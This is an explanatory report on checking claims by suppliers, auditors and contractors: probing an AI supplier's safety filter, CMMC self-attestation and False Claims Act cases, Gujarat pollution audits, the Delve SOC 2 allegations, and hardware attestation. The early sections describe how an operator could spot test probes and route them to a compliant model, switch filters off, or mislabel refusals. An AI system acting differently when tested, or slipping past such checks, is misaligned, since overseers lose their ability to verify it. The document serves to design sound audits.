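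Lapses may not be random either. One per cent of a 30-day month is about seven hours, and an engineer might switch the filter off for that long during an outage. The hospital would miss this if it sent all 299 probes on a different afternoon, but would be sure to catch it if it spread them evenly over the month, about one every two and a half hours. Neither schedule would help if the nurse's question went through a route that nobody had connected to the filter and the probes went through another.

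The hospital also has no trusted copy of the supplier's safety stack to compare with. It could instead record how the system responds to a set of probes on the day it accepts the product, then repeat the probes later and compare the responses. Gao and colleagues suggest the same approach for detecting changes in a model over time. The comparison would show that something had changed since the first day, but not whether the system was right to begin with.

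### When the supplier recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the supplier treats probes like any other request. Cai and colleagues describe how an operator could compare each request with known test questions and send any matches to the genuine model. A supplier could likewise run a filter only on requests it suspects are tests. The chance of hitting a lapse would then be zero, and 299,000 probes would be no better than 299. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and Fang and colleagues say their method offers no cryptographic security against an operator that recognises every probe.

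Testers can make it harder for a supplier to recognise a test. Fang and colleagues' method allows a tester to reuse the same questions, replace them with fresh ones, or rephrase them as ordinary requests. The hospital could take real questions from its nurses, change the details, and send them from ordinary staff accounts at ordinary times. A supplier that skips the filter to save computing costs would still need something rather like it to spot a disguised question about a child's dose. It could much more easily spot a testing account, or a customer that sends 299 questions about children in an hour.

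Even an honest, perfectly representative test cannot show what happened to one past request. If all 299 probes trigger the filter, the hospital can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of such requests escape it. But in a year with 10,000 such requests, nearly 100 could still escape, including the nurse's. Sending the nurse's question again doesn't help, because the supplier may have repaired the filter since. To establish what happened that night, the hospital needs evidence created at the time, such as a receipt for that request.

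### Why answers do not reveal their cause

In the Pentagon dispute, the sworn declarations conflicted with what the blogger's sources said about whether a separate classifier could block requests to Claude. More testing from outside might not have settled this, because two systems with different internal parts can produce exactly the same answers, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*.

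No number of questions can show a customer whether a hosted system's answers come from a model alone or from a model with a layer that adjusts its output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the company running it can add a layer that changes these probabilities before the system picks a word. If the model gives a word probability *P* and the company wants *Q*, the layer multiplies *P* by *Q*/*P*. This works for any *Q*, as long as the model gives some chance to every word that the company wants to be possible. But a different model could assign the probabilities *Q* without a layer, and it would produce the same answers with the same frequencies.

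The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Suppose one model, without an added control, gives a child's dose half the time and refuses half the time. Adding a control multiplies the probability of a dose by 0.02 and the probability of a refusal by 1.98, so the system gives a dose 1% of the time and refuses 99% of the time. Another model has no added control but refuses 99% of the time because of its training. The hospital sees 99 refusals in 100 from either system, but if the contract promises a separate filter, only the first supplier has provided one.

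The proof is about what is possible, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major company secretly steers its models in this way. Real systems rarely give identical answers to every prompt, and a tester with the published weights, the model's internal probabilities or precise response times can often rule out some explanations. Still, in every audit described above, a difference in the answers shows that something is different, and the tester needs other evidence to find out what.

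### What an honest supplier can do

Cai and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide some of that evidence by disclosing the exact version of a model, including any compression, and the log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. Log probabilities are much more sensitive to a change of model than the text is, but the tester also needs a copy of the real model. Suppliers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of them. Several restricted access after researchers used log probabilities to reconstruct more of a model's internal output than the companies had meant to reveal. Cai and colleagues consider the most robust solution to be hardware proof of which model ran, but this requires the supplier to set up special equipment.

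Many suppliers already disclose part of what happens to a request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and software packages in April. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon report which tier of service handled a request, such as priority or standard. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, names the model that answered if the first choice was unavailable. None of the eight provided a portable record of everything that happened to a request. Fixed version names also help, because a customer that repeats its probes needs to know whether the supplier has announced a change since the last test.

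For a safety filter, the most useful step would be for the supplier to label each refusal with the part of the system that produced it. The hospital could then count only the probes that the filter blocked. The supplier could also let approved testers use a copy with the filter switched off, to show which probes the model would answer without it. That is reasonable for a filter on questions about medicines but too dangerous for one that blocks instructions for making weapons. The hospital would also still have to trust the supplier's labels, because a supplier could write "blocked by filter" on a refusal that came from the model and the hospital would see nothing wrong.

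## US government suppliers: from self-assessment to outside certification

For years the US government has asked its suppliers to vouch for their own computer security. Defence contractors score themselves against a fixed list of requirements. The Pentagon planned to make many of them obtain outside certification from 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan in July 2026. Companies selling software to any federal agency had to sign a form about how they wrote it, until the White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026.

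### The 110 requirements and the score

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many keep sensitive but unclassified material, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. The government calls this material controlled unclassified information. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold it to meet the 110 security requirements in Special Publication 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Among other things, a company must limit who can log in, keep audit logs, and write a plan that describes each system and its protections.

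At first a contractor made this promise just by signing a contract that contained it. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. From late 2020 contractors also had to calculate a score and post it in a Pentagon database. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do, so the lowest possible score is −203. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that there is no universal pass mark, and that a company without a written security plan cannot calculate a score.

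The score is still a self-attestation, but it is much easier to check than most self-attestations, because two competent people who go through the list at the same company should reach similar numbers.

### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes these facts, which MORSECORP admitted when it settled in March 2025.

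By reporting 104, the company claimed to have lost only six points. A score of −142 means it lost 252. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, MORSECORP must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements. The absence of some of these controls could have let an attacker significantly exploit its network or steal defence information. For more than four years, MORSECORP had also used an outside email host without ensuring that it met the government's security standards.

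MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the database for another 11 months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. By then, the Pentagon had held the wrong score for nearly two and a half years. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the company's settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

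The consultant's number was far more accurate than the company's, but the consultant reported to MORSECORP, which could keep the result to itself. Bull and Watson's model predicts that a party will withhold an unfavourable document that only it holds. MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, helped the government by filing a lawsuit on its behalf, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

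The admitted facts don't explain how MORSECORP arrived at 104. Someone may have lied or gone through the list carelessly. Either way, an outside assessor reporting to the Pentagon in 2021 would probably have found the gaps.

On 3 November 2026, the contractor ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million in a similar case. The government alleged that consultants had told them in 2018 and again in 2024 that they lacked dozens of the required controls. Those gaps would have meant scores of −59 and 21 if the companies had written the security plans needed to calculate a score. The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

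These cases show how wrong a self-reported score can be, but not how often scores are wrong, because the government mostly hears about contractors whose employees report them. The inspector general's finding is better evidence that the problem was widespread, although it predates the scores.

### Certification by outsiders

In its defence legislation for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to create a consistent framework for contractors' security. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon simplified it in 2021 after contractors complained about its cost and complexity, and completed the main rule in October 2024. CMMC has three levels, based on the sensitivity of the information a company handles.

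| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors | Every three years |

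The Cyber AB, an organisation under contract to the Pentagon, authorises the outside firms. Before a firm can assess others, government assessors check that it meets the 110 requirements itself. Its lead assessors need at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The contractor being assessed pays the firm.

Even a certified company mostly vouches for itself, because the assessors come once every three years and in between the company affirms annually that it still meets the requirements. An engineer could disable a control a month after the assessors leave, and the certificate would remain valid. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to depend less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

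### Why the Pentagon suspended the plan

The Pentagon had planned to introduce certification in four phases, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Self-assessments at the two lower levels became a condition of some contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside certification at level 2 was due a year later. Level 3 certification was to follow in 2027, and the requirements were to extend to all remaining contracts in 2028.

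On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended everything after the first phase because, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and post their scores, and the government will assess a selection of them itself. On 3 September a further memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment.

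The cost of certification is hard to determine because the published figures cover different things. The Pentagon's 2021 estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. The head of SmartCert, a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that it had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That quote included preparing for the assessment and making any fixes needed to pass. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration has cited compliance costs of nearly $600,000 for an individual company and more than 100,000 small businesses affected.

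The larger figures probably include a lot of spending on security controls. But contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016, whether or not anyone checked. If a company must spend $400,000 to get certified on controls it had already promised to have, its promise was false, and the expense is a poor argument against checking. Certification does add the assessor's fee and the paperwork, and these costs are hardest on small firms, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers.

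There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms, and there were 633 certified assessors. If only one in ten of the Pentagon's 200,000 suppliers needed an outside certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 assessments a year. Experts consulted for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees.

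GAO found in March 2026 that Pentagon officials had not documented how they would deal with a shortage. They told GAO that senior officials could waive the assessments. GAO replied that too many waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying what contractors said.

Contractors' responses to the suspension were mixed. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 comments, and over half supported the pause, though many commenters would have had to pay for certification. The Cyber AB defended its market of private assessors as "the converse of bureaucracy", but it has an obvious interest too. So does Redspin, which employs certified assessors and surveyed contractors that summer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of Redspin's respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors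 surveyed, which hire subcontractors, were relaxing their demands for certification. If that is representative, many small firms will still need a certificate because their customers want one.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the Pentagon's reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. At the November hearing, SmartCert's head said the task force thought clearer marking of sensitive information could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Officials often mark a whole package of drawings when only a small part needs protection. Clearer marking would keep outside certification for the companies that matter most, which seems better than relying on every company's own score. The suspension was still in force at the time of the hearing.

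The Pentagon decided that certification cost too much. Cost is reasonable to consider, but the Pentagon did not cite more reliable self-assessment as a reason, and it now depends on the same kind of score that MORSECORP got wrong by 246 points.

### The software form

The form for software suppliers originated in an executive order of May 2021. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the companies whose software they used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote a common form so that a supplier could give every agency the same statement, and the process became standard across the government in 2024. A company that signed the form declared that it followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the computers it built the software on and checking the code for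 vulnerabilities.

The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the federal procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then, on 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the common requirement in memorandum M-26-05, complaining of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). OMB also argued that the old policy had distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected the risk from insecure hardware.

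OMB was right that a signature does not make software secure. A company can follow every listed practice and still ship a serious flaw, and the same form went to suppliers of very different products. OMB's description of the attestation as burdensome is more doubtful. Lipner, executive director of the software industry body SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organisation did not find it especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework for secure software. He adds that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the whole framework and document this in its normal work. Smaller suppliers without such a programme may have found the attestation harder.

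Agencies can still use the software attestation form, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes. The law firm expects more uncertainty for suppliers because each agency can now ask for something different. An agency that asks for nothing no longer gets the supplier's signed statement, which was weak evidence of security but would have been useful in court if it turned out to be false.

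### What makes a false statement expensive

The best argument for self-attestation is that lying to the government can be costly. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor that asks for payment while hiding its failure to meet a security requirement can be liable even if no attacker exploits the failure.

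The Act also lets anyone who knows of a fraud file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich. Berich received $851,000, and ILC's former head of security received $2.35 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department began pursuing cybersecurity fraud under the Act in 2021. Whistleblowers started 11 of those cases.

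The settlements continued after the Pentagon suspended outside certification. In September Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay just over $2 million (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). Ten days after the ILC settlement, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over allegations from two whistleblowers (Crowell & Moring, *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics*, 2026). LOGZONE, a much smaller contractor, had settled for $507,144 in June (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*, 2026).

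This system has advantages over certification. The head of security is there every day and knows where the problems are, whereas an assessor visits every three years. The government doesn't have to train thousands of assessors, and honest companies don't have to pay for assessments. In terms of the earlier calculation about the hospital's filter, the reward raises the chance that someone discovers a breach, the insider's documents raise the chance of proving it, and the Act multiplies the damages.

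The threat of a settlement may still not deter enough contractors. Half of ILC's $13 million was restitution, so the company paid twice the government's estimated loss. Suppose a contractor saves $1 million by ignoring the requirements and the government loses the same amount. If the contractor expects to pay $2 million if caught, ignoring the requirements is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above one half. Even if it expects to pay the full three times the loss, that chance must be above one third to deter it. Arnold & Porter count only ten settlements, up to and including ILC's, that involved the 110 requirements. Nobody knows how many contractors have ignored them, but if even 100 have, about one in ten has settled so far. Legal fees, lost contracts and per-claim penalties make cheating riskier than this calculation suggests, and other cases may still be under seal.

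The system also depends on an insider who knows the truth and is willing to act on it. ILC's former head of security alleged that he raised his concerns internally and the company did not act on them. Someone who sues their employer risks their career for a reward that may take years to arrive. In a small company, the owner may be the only person who understands both the security controls and the score.

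Insiders can't report a failure they don't know about, and the False Claims Act doesn't punish honest mistakes, however serious. For example, when Microsoft's Copilot summarised confidential emails because of a code error, there was no sign that anyone had lied about it. An outside assessor can find honest mistakes as well as lies.

The Act also protects only the government's money. If a supplier charged the Pentagon for a safety stack it had secretly switched off, an engineer could sue under the Act. A private hospital would generally have to rely on its contract, unless the false statement also led to a claim on federal funds. The Act would not help an AI supplier that suspected the Pentagon of breaking its promises, as Anthropic might have done.

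### Whether AI safety controls have a comparable standard

The scoring system helped make MORSECORP's false statement easy to prove. The company had reported one score, its consultant had calculated another from the same list of 110 controls, and the difference was too large to dismiss as a matter of opinion. A whistleblower at an AI company would usually have a harder time, because AI safety has no generally accepted list of controls with points for each. NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Both are mainly about having sensible processes, so a company could follow either one and still run a filter that blocked almost nothing.

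Parts of a safety stack could easily have a definite standard. The hospital's supplier might state that version 4 of the filter checks every answer, that its threshold is 0.8, that two named managers must approve any change, and that the system keeps a record of every request for two years. If a manager raised the threshold alone, an engineer could prove the statement false with a single message or change ticket. "We maintain industry-leading safeguards" is so vague that the engineer could hardly disprove it.

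A standard for how well a control works is harder to write. A promise that the filter blocks 99% of requests for children's doses depends on which requests count, just as the error rate that Pieces advertised depended on what counted as severe. The parties could agree on a fixed set of test questions, but the supplier could then tune the filter to them. The 110 requirements mostly avoid this problem by specifying what a company must do, but a company with a perfect score can still suffer a break-in.

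Limits on use are the least definite. Terms like "mass surveillance" and "all lawful purposes" are so loose that an insider with a complete record of what an analyst did could still be unable to show that anyone had made a false statement about it.

A detailed list would also go out of date. NIST published a new revision of its 110 requirements in May 2024, but nearly two years later the Pentagon's programme still used the 2020 version. Officials told the GAO that updating assessors' training and exams after a rule change could take up to a year. People find new ways around AI filters much faster than that. A supplier bound to an old list might keep an obsolete filter running just to comply, the kind of misplaced effort OMB complained about. The contract could instead let the supplier replace a control, as long as it gave the customer a signed and dated description of the new one. Each description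 would have to be specific enough for an engineer to disprove later if it were false.

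## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

The contractors in the Pentagon's certification programme pay the firms that assess them, and most audit markets work similarly. An auditor may lose a client by reporting problems, and may gain several by becoming known for favourable reports. The best experimental evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditing in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the rules for some auditors but not others.

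### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant in the category the trial studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and it could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

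Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to follow new rules for two years from 2009, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts.

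- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time) from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat, but the visits were unannounced.
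- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were, so the auditors had falsely reported roughly 29% of readings as compliant. On average, the auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that gap is about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

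Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants clean up only as far as the law requires, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too.

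Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to around 5% of readings, and the average understatement shrank by nearly 70%. Better firms joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

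About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In the original paper, the fall in air pollution alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.11 standard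 deviations, though they give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

### Why nobody knows which rule did the work

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial measures only the effect of the package. Measuring each part's effect would have required a separate group of plants for each part, and 473 plants were too few.

Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for the first group at that time could also have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a college had recently checked their work there.

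Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with some checking. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. The trial is therefore not evidence that the cheapest part of the package would work on its own.

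Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not report whether the audits have stayed accurate. The reforms were tested for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the auditors' measurements might eventually collude with them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits.

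### The allegations against Delve

Software companies often show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. The company normally chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. The auditor is supposed to design its own tests, weigh the evidence and reach its own conclusions. The hospital could not normally learn from a clean SOC 2 report, or from other accountants' reports on procedures, whether its filter recognises a dangerous dose.

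Delve sold software that was supposed to use AI to get companies through these audits quickly. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it after dropping out of MIT in 2023. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $300 million and won a place at Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme. In December 2025 a spreadsheet with links to clients' confidential audit reports leaked, and someone anonymously emailed hundreds of clients to say the reports were fraudulent.

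DeepDelver, an anonymous writer whose employer was one of those clients, alleged in *Delve* (March 2026) that the company Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the audit firms simply signed them. The platform allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, which a customer could adopt with a click. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of recent clients had used one of two audit firms, both Indian "certification mills" behind American shell companies. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), the accusation was that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature.

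The price DeepDelver describes is low, like those in Gujarat. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place. A start-up with plenty of investors' money might sell at a loss to win customers, so the low price alone doesn't prove that work was skipped.

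DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission makes the account somewhat more believable, since it embarrasses the writer's employer. It also suggests that this customer, like many plants in Gujarat, wanted a favourable report more than a thorough one.

### Delve's reply and what followed

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing or faking any reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network, whose firms it called established and accredited. It argued that reports look alike because companies adopt the same standard controls, and said the ready-made minutes were templates for customers to edit.

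By Delve's own account, a customer received a draft report before the auditors tested the controls. This could be proper, because a company normally describes its own systems in a SOC 2 report, but it would not be if the draft already contained test results. Whether the practice was proper therefore depends on what the drafts contained and what the auditors did after receiving them.

Nearly identical audit reports, like pollution readings bunched below a limit, are suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. In Gujarat, a second measurement ruled out an innocent explanation for the pollution readings. Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, which could provide a similar check. But unless good records survive, a new audit won't show whether the same controls were running the previous autumn or whether the first auditor ever tested them.

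Delve's later statement was more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. It was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards and had halted any automation that touched the audit process. These changes fit the allegations, but an innocent company might also make them if its customers were leaving. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and started a smear campaign. If that is true, it is a reason to doubt the accuser's motives, but it does not show that the reports were sound. The claim that data was stolen also effectively confirms that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's.

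Investors and customers began distancing themselves from Delve before the allegations were proven. Kocalar confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about the investment and later restored the main one. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced moves to rival platforms. However, Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Lovable may already have left, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the published client lists with caution.

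Scape, a Delve customer, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. This could well be true even if every allegation is correct, because a company can have working controls and a worthless audit. But Scape's own customers would then have only its word for the controls, when a SOC 2 report is meant to give them independent assurance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also warns that if the certifications were flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

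The departures show that people had lost confidence in Delve, but they don't prove that it committed fraud. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Companies have reason to pay for an auditor's reports only while their customers believe them, so a large audit firm that lies for one client risks losing the fees of all the others. Duflo and colleagues accept that this risk gives auditors better incentives in markets with a few big firms. In a companion paper, they also found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

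But the companies that choose an auditor may want it to have a different reputation than the readers of its reports do. A plant that expects to fail will look for a lenient auditor, and most plants in Gujarat could find one. The strongest evidence against relying on reputation comes from the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules. They had the same reputation to protect at every plant, yet they reported more honestly where the new rules applied.

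Using large firms does not solve this problem either. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit rating agencies, a market with a few famous firms. The research compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Delve suffered severe reputational damage within weeks, but only after somebody leaked hundreds of reports. A customer normally sees one supplier's report, which looks normal, and can't know that 492 others have the same wording. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask who performed the audit, which systems it covered and when the testing took place, and to be curious if dozens of organisations all report zero incidents. A single customer can follow most of this advice, but can't do the last part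 without seeing the other organisations' reports. A regulator or industry body that received every report could easily compare them, and reputational penalties would then depend less on leaks.

### What would carry over to AI

A plant that emits too much dust today will probably still do so in ten days, so a second auditor can check the first one's work. The same is true of some claims about an AI safety control. If the hospital's supplier keeps a copy of the exact filter that an auditor tested, a second auditor can inspect its settings and send it the same questions. Someone should investigate if the two auditors get very different results.

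A second visit can't show in the same way whether the filter ran on the nurse's question, because the log may be the only evidence left. If the supplier had edited the log, or the software had failed to record the lapse, both auditors would reach the same wrong conclusion.

Lapses in a filter may also be much rarer than false readings were in Gujarat. If an auditor falsifies 29% of readings, the chance that nine randomly chosen repeat measurements all miss the false ones is

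0.71⁹ ≈ 0.046

so nine repeats have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This treats the readings as independent and the repeat measurements as exact. For an auditor that conceals a lapse affecting 1% of requests, it would take 299, as with the hospital's probes, and each request would need a reliable record to check against.

Another way to test an auditor comes from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues mention. In it, an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Duflo and colleagues considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself. Rahman's idea may be more useful for an AI system. The supplier could run a test copy with the filter off for ten randomly chosen minutes, and an auditor that reported the filter had run all month would fail. This would work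 only if nobody warned the auditor, and a supplier that pays the auditor has a reason to warn it.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they all took standard measurements by standard methods. Few organisations could examine a large AI company's safety stack, and each would need time to learn how it worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to put a lot of work into understanding a client. Gujarat also had a regulator that could impose an auditor on a plant, whereas AI companies still largely negotiate the terms on which they admit assessors.

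In a more modest arrangement, a hospital and its supplier could agree by contract on a list of five acceptable auditors, draw one by lot, and each pay half of a fixed fee into a separate account before the work began. A second firm from the list could repeat a fifth of the tests. The supplier could not then shop for a lenient auditor or withhold payment for an unwelcome report. With only five firms on the list, however, the second firm might go easy on the first because their roles could be reversed the next year.

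The contract would also need to require an audit and penalize a bad result. In Gujarat, about three plants in ten filed no audit in a typical year, although they risked closure under the law, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old rules these included especially dirty plants. The plants that cleaned up after honest audits were mostly those facing severe penalties. A supplier that can refuse an audit, or fail one without penalty, has much less reason to keep its filter on.

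## Hardware proof that a guardrail ran

To establish what happened to the nurse's question, the hospital needs a record that the supplier's engineers could not have produced with the filter off. Remote attestation can provide one by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot easily read or change what runs there.

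### How remote attestation works

When a computer loads a program into a TEE, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. The same program always produces the same hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash.

The hardware then digitally signs the measurement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the related public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of the company's Blackwell GPUs (chips that run large models) receives a private key during manufacture, and no software can read it. Certificates from the hardware's maker link such keys to genuine hardware, so a supplier can't imitate a TEE with ordinary software.

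The customer also has to know which measurement to expect. If the program's source code is public, the customer can build the program and calculate the hash independently. Otherwise, the customer has to accept a hash from someone else. The attestation must be recent too. Phala's *Private Inference*, a page from a company that sells attested AI services, describes customer software that sends a random number with each attestation request and checks the signed reply on the customer's own machine. A supplier can't reuse an old attestation because it would not contain the new number.

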